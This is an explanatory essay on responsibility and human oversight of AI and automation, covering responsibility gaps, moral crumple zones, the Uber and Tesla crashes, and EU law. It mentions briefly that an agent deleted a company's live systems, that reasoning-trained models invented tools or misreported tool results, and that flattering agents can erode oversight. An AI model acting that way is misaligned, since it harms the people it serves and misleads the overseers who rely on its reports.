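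None of these experiments directly supports the next link, from a weaker sense of agency to weaker monitoring. Berberian and colleagues left the connection with performance to future research. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, yet people still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. Looking isn't enough, then, but the drivers may simply have expected the car to brake. Vantrepotte and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system that announced its intentions improved people's sense of agency and their performance. But the announcements could have improved performance directly, by telling people what was about to happen. And if effort strengthens binding, as Vantrepotte and colleagues believe, monitoring more may instead make people feel more in control.

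The sense of agency and felt responsibility can fall together. In *Only giving orders?*, a 2018 experiment in which participants could deliver electric shocks, they rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they followed orders. They also gave longer interval estimates under orders, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. But the orders could have caused both changes without either causing the other, and in other experiments the two did not change together. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* found that felt responsibility differed between people who gave commands and people who passed them on, while interval estimates did not differ measurably.

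Something similar may happen with AI advice. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when bystanders might be harmed. They felt less responsible when an AI system supported them, whether it was aggressive or cautious. The implicit measure of agency rose in the morally difficult cases. The cadets' feeling was not necessarily mistaken, since the system had influenced their decisions, but it doesn't determine how responsible they actually were.

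The last link, that supervisors who feel less responsible check less, is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. To test the whole argument, an experimenter would have to change people's sense of agency while keeping the machine, the information and the workload the same. Offering a choice might do this, since *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more alternatives to choose from. The experimenter could let some supervisors choose between two equally good plans before an agent starts work, and assign one of the same plans to the others. If those who chose also caught more of the agent's errors, that would be the first good reason to design for the feeling of control as a safety measure.

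## Who is responsible when the machine errs

Supervisors who feel little responsibility for a machine's errors may still be responsible for them, and others may feel guilty about errors they could not have prevented. It is hard to decide who is responsible, partly because people use "responsibility" to mean several things.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a plant operator relies on a gas detector that has just passed inspection. The detector fails without warning, and a leak injures a maintenance worker. The operator helped cause the injury by keeping the process running. The operator had a duty to watch for leaks, but carried it out properly and so deserves no blame. The injured worker can still reasonably expect the operator to explain what happened. The plant's owner may owe the worker compensation, even if the owner was not careless either.

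One person can therefore cause a harm while others have the duty, deserve the blame, or owe an explanation or compensation. An operator who sleeps through a quiet night shift deserves blame but has harmed nobody.

A responsibility gap arises when it seems that someone should be held responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, understands the missing responsibility as blame, which he separates from a moral duty to compensate the victim. He adds that the machine's autonomy must be the reason nobody is to blame, which excludes ordinary bad luck. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think there are several gaps and that closing one can leave another open. For example, an insurer may pay a victim in full without anyone explaining what went wrong.

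### Matthias's argument

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn cause harms for which nobody is responsible. One of his examples is an office tower whose lifts learn from the movements of the people in it. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts have changed their own settings since leaving the factory. The argument runs roughly like this:

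1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. Ordinary machines give somebody that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described is responsible for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
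3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works. The manufacturer cannot predict what it will do, and no manual can tell the operator.
4. Supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine has information that people lack or acts too fast for them.
5. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator therefore has enough control to be responsible, and nor does anyone else.

Matthias also held that errors are unavoidable in machines that learn by trial and error. A lift that is learning where to wait must sometimes wait on the wrong floor. He thought society would accept these errors, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.

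The third premise does not exactly fit most of today's AI models. They generally do not change themselves while people use them, so a developer can test the version it releases. But developers often do not know which features of a situation a model relies on, as Endsley pointed out, and agents encounter situations that nobody tested. Developers' foresight is therefore still limited, but they have more control than the lift manufacturer because they decide when a version is ready.

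Matthias accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treated this as a separate issue, but many of his critics think it is the main one.

### Controlling a risk instead of an outcome

The first premise may require more control than people ever have. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, cite evidence from cognitive science that people have limited knowledge of, and control over, even their own actions. If people are responsible for those actions anyway, the same limits alone cannot excuse those who use AI. Matthias could reply that people at least shape their own habits over the years. A driver who brakes without thinking once learned to do so, but a supervisor may have had no part in training the machine.

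Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control, but argues that people who deploy a machine have it. In his example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol an area and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Himmelreich holds that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

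- if the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The bombing of these soldiers fails the first test, because in a similar situation the drone might have recognised the surrender. The risk of a wrongful attack passes both tests, because it exists whenever the commander sends the drone and disappears if the commander keeps it on the ground. Similarly, the owner of the office tower controls whether its tenants risk a long wait.

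This refutes the claim that nobody controls anything relevant, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame. It seems unfair to blame somebody for a bad result if the risk was reasonable to take. Himmelreich allows for this, since he thinks a responsible person may owe only an explanation and perhaps an apology. His argument also applies only to people who could have chosen not to use the machine. A commander or a company director usually has that choice, but an employee assigned to watch the machine usually doesn't.

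### When everyone was careful

Königs objects that unpredictability does not excuse carelessness. He describes an engineer who sends out a vehicle knowing that she cannot predict its behaviour, and who makes no effort to find out what could go wrong. The vehicle injures bystanders. She is to blame, because being unable to predict its behaviour was a reason to take more care. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when one does arise.

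He also doubts that such gaps would do much harm. The main fear is that people will stop taking care if nobody can blame them for what a machine does, but others can still blame and punish them for being careless. It may also be fair to make people pay for damage that was not their fault.

This is a strong objection to the idea that AI excuses everyone who builds or uses it. The objection is harder to apply to new machines, because nobody has settled how much care is enough. Even if a company tested its agent as thoroughly as its competitors did, experts may disagree about whether that was reasonable. Königs also sets aside what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which a harm results from small contributions by many people. The problem is older than AI, but agents make it common, because one company may train the model, another build the agent and a third give it access to customer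 records.

Robert Sparrow, who writes about military robots, has a different worry. He argues that armies owe it to the people they kill that someone be responsible for their deaths, and that killing them without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. Königs replies that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, and that autonomous weapons might do this better than soldiers. This reply depends on whether such weapons would be more careful, which is a separate and open question.

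Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, thinks it makes no sense to accept that a responsibility gap exists and be indifferent to it, because the term already implies that something is missing. The disagreement with Königs is partly about how to define the term, since Königs had written that he would deny that gaps exist if the definition included the claim that somebody ought to be responsible.

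In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap when machines cause harm. John Danaher summarises the argument as a dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If responsibility for the harm traces back to a person, there is no gap. If it does not, nobody is an appropriate target of blame, so it is a mistake to demand one, and there is still no gap.

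The second half is less convincing, because people may keep demanding someone to blame even without good reason. Danaher calls the mismatch between this demand and the lack of a guilty person a "retribution gap". The public can then blame an innocent person for an accident that was nobody's fault.

Others accept that there are gaps and propose ways to fill them. Christian List suggests treating some AI systems like companies, which people already hold responsible as groups. But unlike a company, an AI system has no money to pay a fine unless somebody provides it. Maximilian Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* whether a person could take responsibility simply by declaring it, much as people give consent. A hospital director could plausibly take on a duty to explain a diagnostic system's mistakes this way, but it is much less plausible that a declaration could make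 a careful director deserve blame.

Similar disagreements have now arisen over AI agents. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) write that no single person fully controls what an agent does, and that agents act faster than people can intervene. But they also point out that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, somebody gave it permission to do so and somebody approved its use. This second point supports the critics, because those people could have prevented the harm. Matthias seems to have shifted his emphasis in this direction. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

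### The person nearest to the accident

While philosophers were asking whether anyone is responsible, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) worried in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest person would take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

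Elish's first example is the accident at Three Mile Island. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of water, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. No control room display showed the water level directly, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident much worse, but designers had chosen what the displays showed, and managers had put off dealing with a pipe that had been clogging for weeks.

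Rules can also place blame on the operator. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. According to Elish, regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to regain control, only the pilot can be at fault under the rules. Elish thinks this helps explain why American news reports on Air France 447 focused on the crew.

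Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients' lawyers sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians were not blamed because they could not have known about the malfunction, and because the accidents became public only about two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced them to the software.

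Elish picked these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take too much blame. She also gives no method for deciding how much blame they deserve. The crews at Three Mile Island and on Air France 447 made serious mistakes, and they could deserve some blame and still have received far more than their share.

The same accident can produce both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone, because the first concerns the blame people deserve and the second concerns the blame they receive. Suppose a self-driving delivery van mistakes an unusual trailer for open road and hits it. Its makers tested it thoroughly, and the employee supervising it was paying attention but had only half a second to brake. If nobody was careless, nobody deserves blame, which leaves a responsibility gap. If the employer then dismisses the supervisor for failing to brake, the supervisor is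 in a moral crumple zone.

Trying to close the responsibility gap can even create a moral crumple zone. A bank might require an employee to approve each of an agent's loan decisions so that somebody is always responsible. If the employee has ten seconds per decision, they can be blamed for the decisions but have no real control over them.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, defined it by two conditions. They argue that it is not enough for a person to be present, for example to press a button whenever a light comes on.

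The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons, even when circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers at first but failed when shown a husky in the snow. A weapon that recognised enemy soldiers in a similar way would work only by luck.

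The relevant reasons don't have to be the operator's. A self-driving car should obey speed limits even if its passenger is in a hurry, because it should respond to the reasons of the public and its lawmakers. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control over it.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, or is in a position to. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think that only commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both requirements,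 and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this creates a responsibility gap.

The two conditions help designers by suggesting practical changes. A company can train drivers in a car's limits, or a city can keep automated cars away from pedestrians they cannot handle safely. But somebody still has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. The conditions also don't ensure that the operator has any control. A well-informed manager at head office could satisfy the tracing condition even if the employee watching the machine has no time to stop it.

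### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its final report, published in 2019, that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

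The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent the car from braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The car was travelling at about 43 mph and hit Herzberg at 39. If it had immediately begun to slow by 7 metres per second every second, it would have slowed to about 15 mph by the time it reached her.

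The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It added that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers ineffectively and done too little about their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Investigators believed she had been watching a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

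People had chosen the delay, disabled the Volvo's brakes and failed to plan for pedestrians away from crosswalks, so there was no responsibility gap, even if the car's behaviour surprised Uber. In Königs's terms, too much of what happened was due to carelessness for the machine's autonomy to excuse anyone.

It is harder to say whether Vasquez was in a moral crumple zone. Elish, who wrote before the final report, thought the crash could be an example and noted that the Tempe police chief had quickly suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. But Vasquez had more control than the supervisor of the delivery van. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact, so Vasquez deserved some blame. If she was treated unfairly, it was because she alone faced criminal punishment, although Uber had given her a job that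 people are known to do badly and barely checked how she did it.

Tracking failed because the car did not respond properly to a person in its path. Whether tracing failed is less clear. The definition requires only that Uber's managers were in a position to understand the software's limits and their own responsibility, and they were. They might well have failed a condition that required actual understanding. Counting what managers could have known is better for establishing fault after a crash, but a company that wants to prevent one needs managers who actually understand the software's limits and their own responsibility.

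### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to make them pay attention and had exaggerated what the system could do. McGee, who had settled with the victims separately, testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

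In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are closer to an expression of blame than to compensation. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, more than the victims' entire losses, although it bore only a third of the fault.

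Tesla said immediately that it would appeal the verdict. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn it or order a new trial. Even if the verdict stands, the jury's division of fault does not bind juries in other cases.

The jury evidently found both parties at fault, so it saw no responsibility gap. It gave McGee most of the fault but declined to make him a moral crumple zone. In terms of tracing, McGee resembled the commanders who accept responsibility for a weapon but overestimate it, because he knew he was responsible for the car but thought it could do more than it could. The case against Tesla was essentially that it understood Autopilot's limits and left drivers to misjudge them.

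### How people divide the blame

Experiments can test whether people tend to blame operators too much. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to step in. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

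Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that legislation might regulate shared control better than lawsuits. The Uber case fits their finding quite well, while the Florida verdict fits it in the percentages of fault but not in the punitive damages. It is also hard to tell whether participants were wrong to blame the human more, since many people think only humans can deserve blame.

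People can be harsher on machines that drive alone. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed a driver less if the situation was difficult, but generally blamed automated cars more than human drivers. People may therefore blame automation more when nobody is supervising it than when there is a person beside it to blame.

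Medicine raises a related problem, because a clinician who overrules an AI system leaves evidence of having ignored a warning. Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues tested the effect in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Participants acted as jurors and read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. The radiologist had either worked without AI, or used a system that missed the problem too or one that detected it. The share of participants who sided with the patient was:

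| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI detected it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Agreeing with the AI did little to reduce the blame compared with not using it, while disagreeing with it clearly increased the blame. Some participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the system was wrong. That is sensible, because ignoring a system that gives many false alarms is not very careless.

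An earlier experiment had more mixed results. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked roughly 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. If an AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended an unusual treatment, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice.

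Participants in both studies judged short written cases, without hearing witnesses or discussing the verdict with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to real trials. The direction of the effect still matters if doctors expect it. A radiologist worried about lawsuits might follow up everything the AI marks, because an unnecessary test is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. Hospitals that rely on radiologists to correct the AI would then get less independent judgement than they are paying for.

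### Changing who is responsible

Lawmakers can decide before a harm occurs who must prevent it and who must pay for it, even if philosophers still disagree about who deserves blame. Matthias noted that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. While a car that the government has authorised as self-driving is driving itself, this "user-in-charge" is generally not criminally responsible for how it drives. If the car asks the user to take over, it must allow time to do so, and the user loses this protection once that time runs out. The user keeps other duties, such as having insurance.

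Under the 2024 Act, a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", becomes responsible for ensuring that the car keeps driving safely and legally. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and it is a crime to withhold safety information from them or give them false information. A separate 2018 law covers compensation. The insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for fully implementing the 2024 Act.

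The Act does much to prevent moral crumple zones, but only for users of authorised cars. Autopilot, as McGee used it, required constant supervision, and Vasquez was testing a car that was not ready for public use, so neither would have been a user-in-charge. Drivers who must watch a partly automated car all the time therefore remain responsible for it, even though people do this poorly. The Act partly addresses this problem by banning marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it can't.

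The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. To get compensation, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can therefore owe compensation even when, on Matthias's argument, it deserves no blame.

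Defects in AI can be very hard to prove, so the directive helps claimants. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

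The directive would also divide the compensation differently. The Florida court made Tesla pay only its third of the victims' $129 million in losses, plus punitive damages. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. The victims could claim the full $129 million from the manufacturer, which would then have to seek the driver's share from him.

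Medsker and Virmani describe the withdrawal of a different EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, as part of a retreat from accountability. That proposal would have made it easier to sue companies for carelessness in using AI. The new directive does not cover such carelessness. It also compensates only individuals, and excludes property and data used for work. If an agent deletes a company's customer database, the company has to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other law.

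Manufacturers also keep a defence similar to Matthias's argument. In most cases they can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A manufacturer might argue that nobody could have foreseen what its AI would do. The victim could reply that everyone knew it would sometimes make serious errors, even if nobody could predict which ones. Courts will have to decide whether the defect is the specific error or the general tendency to make such errors.

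## What makes human oversight effective, and what the law requires

Liability rules decide who pays after a machine has caused harm. Lawmakers also try to prevent harm by requiring human oversight, in which people monitor an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. An inspector can easily check whether a company has put a person beside the machine, but not whether that person makes harm less likely. Uber's safety driver in Tempe, for example, was present for the whole trip but did not prevent the fatal crash.

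### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They hold that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- They have causal power, meaning they can change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button gives them none.
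- They have epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the system, the risks and the effects of each possible intervention.
- They have self-control, meaning they can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who is half asleep, or whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, does not.
- They have fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk and weigh it sensibly against other interests.

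How much of each they need depends on the system. Someone working next to a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university's admissions staff may only need to be free to disregard the software's advice.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions. An effective overseer is then someone who is responsible in this sense and also wants to do the job properly. This is awkward for employers, because if a worker could not have known that a payment was fraudulent, the worker was not responsible for stopping it, but the company also lacked effective oversight.

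The weak point of these conditions is the word "enough". After an overseer misses an error, anyone can say that the person didn't know enough or wasn't attentive enough, so the conditions can be used to explain every failure but not to predict one. To use them in advance, a company has to measure something, such as how many errors its reviewers catch.

The conditions can also affect each other. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash. The workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggest that the job itself also matters, because a stimulating task and some autonomy help people stay attentive.

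### A clerk with a daily target

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that proposes refunds, and a clerk who approves or rejects each one. The clerk's target is 400 decisions in a seven-hour day, or one every 63 seconds. Approving a refund based only on the agent's summary takes 20 seconds. Checking the summary against the customer's records takes three minutes.

The clerk has causal power as long as the agent waits for an answer. If the agent pays automatically after a minute, the clerk can no longer stop refunds that take longer than a minute to check.

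Knowledge is a bigger problem. If *x* is the number of refunds the clerk checks properly, the day's work in seconds is:

180*x* + 20(400 − *x*) = 25,200

That gives about 107 refunds, or 27% of the total, if the clerk takes no breaks. For the rest, the clerk knows only what the agent has written. The clerk's self-control will also suffer over seven hours in which nearly every proposal is correct.

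The clerk's good intentions may weaken during the day, especially if a bonus depends on meeting the target and each rejection requires a written reason. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let doubtful outputs stand.

Training or a better stop button would do little for this clerk, because the target limits how many refunds the clerk can check properly. If the shop halved the target to 200 refunds, the clerk could check 132 of them properly, or 66%.

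### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make a more pessimistic claim, that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities people need to do it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Agents can do costly or irreversible damage, and testing cannot reveal all their errors beforehand, so people have to supervise them while they work.
2. Supervising them well takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
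3. Extended use of AI weakens these abilities.
4. Developers and employers do little to prevent this. They tell users to check the agent's work but give them few means of doing so.
5. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident reports that are easy to skim, and later agents will be even harder to oversee.

The evidence for the different parts of this argument varies a great deal:

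| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong advice from AI | Experiments |
| Supervisors of agents lose track of what is happening | Experiments on older automation, applied to agents by analogy |
| Approving an agent's requests dulls attention | Mostly users' own accounts |
| Extended use of AI weakens skill and judgement | Studies of other tasks, such as essay writing and colonoscopy |
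| Training on approvals makes oversight worse | A hypothesis, based partly on evidence that users prefer and trust flattering AI models |

The users' accounts include a programmer's blog post, an anonymous comment on Reddit and an essay by a doctor who stopped using AI to take notes. They help identify what bothers people, but people who are content with their agents have less reason to write about them.

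The main claim also depends on treating use and oversight as the same thing, but a student who has a chatbot write an essay is not supervising an agent. To show that oversight itself does the damage, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents and compare them with similar people who don't. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such study, and the related evidence is mixed. Students who built a program with a coding agent understood it less well, but experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear decline after using AI.

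It is plausible that overseeing machines makes people worse at overseeing them, but nobody has yet tested this properly. There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that current products give people a supervisory task they do badly from the first day. That would be enough to justify most of the remedies, though not the ones meant to restore lost skills.

### Three replies to critics

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code already seem to have adapted, by approving fewer individual steps and interrupting more often.

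The paper's other evidence against adaptation is weaker. It cites brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity while people wrote with an AI system, but this may only reflect lower effort at the time. It also cites a finding that training models to reason better made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had done. Better models could still make fewer errors overall, in which case an inattentive overseer would do less harm.

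Others think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that somebody has to read the explanations, which can be wrong. This seems right, since the refund clerk has no time to read a longer explanation, and a better screen would not change the clerk's target.

The most ambitious objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to oversee them. The paper's best reply is that developers often train models on users' preferences, and users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. Another reply is that laws and safety frameworks currently require oversight, but a legal requirement doesn't show that oversight works. Human review could also stop being worthwhile before agents are perfect, because reviewers introduce errors of their own.

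### Remedies and their costs

If overseers record their own view before seeing the machine's, the machine cannot influence it. The record also lets an employer see later who was right. The best direct evidence comes from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which 199 people chose low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These people relied on wrong advice less than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The method also takes time, because the clerk would have to read the customer's records before seeing each proposal. The shop would have time for this only with large refunds or a random sample. It is even less practical for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps.

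Limits on what an agent may do without approval let the overseer concentrate on the decisions that matter. Suppose three quarters of the shop's refunds are under $50 and the agent may pay these without approval. The clerk has 100 refunds left to decide each day and can check all of them in five hours. If the agent gets 1% of the other 300 wrong, the shop loses at most $150 a day. The payment system should enforce the limit, because an agent might misread an instruction. It should also cap each customer's daily total, or one large refund could go through as ten small ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite no experiment showing that such limits make overseers more accurate. The limits also make the agent less useful, and somebody has to set them before knowing everything the agent might do.

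Employers can plant errors to test whether overseers are paying attention. Airports already do this in baggage screening, where software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. An employer could insert a refund known to be wrong, block the payment if the clerk approves it, and offer a break or retraining to clerks who miss several. The airports' experience shows that planting errors is practical, but it is weaker evidence about agents, whose errors are more varied than the objects screeners look for.

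Employers would also need many planted errors to judge one person. A clerk who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true detection rate between about 44% and 97%. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows the range to 71–87%, but planting 100 errors at one per working day takes 20 weeks.

Surveillance is a more serious drawback. Besides planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people spend on each review, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are high. They acknowledge that employers could use these data to evaluate workers, and that people may change their behaviour to score well. For example, a clerk who knows that software is timing each review can leave a file open for three minutes without reading it. Reporting results only for whole teams would protect individuals, but then the employer would not know who needed a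 break.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. It can relieve boredom and provides some unaided practice. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a version of this in a flight simulation. Participants who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes detected more of the automation's failures after handing it back. This is good evidence that a short spell of manual work can improve monitoring, though the automation was much simpler than an AI agent and the study was too short to test for lasting skill. Rotation requires more trained people, and each newcomer needs time to learn what a long-running agent has already done.

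The last remedy is to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits from approval. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must choose the best candidates and also correct the software's unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to interview people who look less suitable. A separate overseer would avoid this conflict, but neither paper cites an experiment on whether separation catches more errors. Separation costs another salary, and the new overseer may know less about the work. If the employer blames the overseer for every bad approval but never for a delay, the overseer may also reject too much. Someone who uses a coding agent alone would have to ask a colleague to review the code, which takes back some of the time the agent saved.

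### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes oversight duties only for "high-risk" AI. This includes systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their name. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

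- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it in their workplace. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

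Sterz and colleagues find their first three conditions reflected in these articles, but little about fitting intentions. Neither article mentions production targets. A worker could argue that an employer who sets an impossible target has failed to provide the necessary support, but courts have not had to consider that argument because the duties do not apply yet.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so a provider that has sold one unit in time can go on selling identical ones. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August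 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

Neither article is likely to protect the refund clerk, because approving refunds is not a listed use. The same is true of most programmers who supervise coding agents. Their employers have only a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI, and under the 2026 amendments they need not guarantee any particular level of it. However, the list includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers. If the shop bought an AI system to judge how alert its clerks were, that system might itself need human oversight.

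### Robots and other machinery

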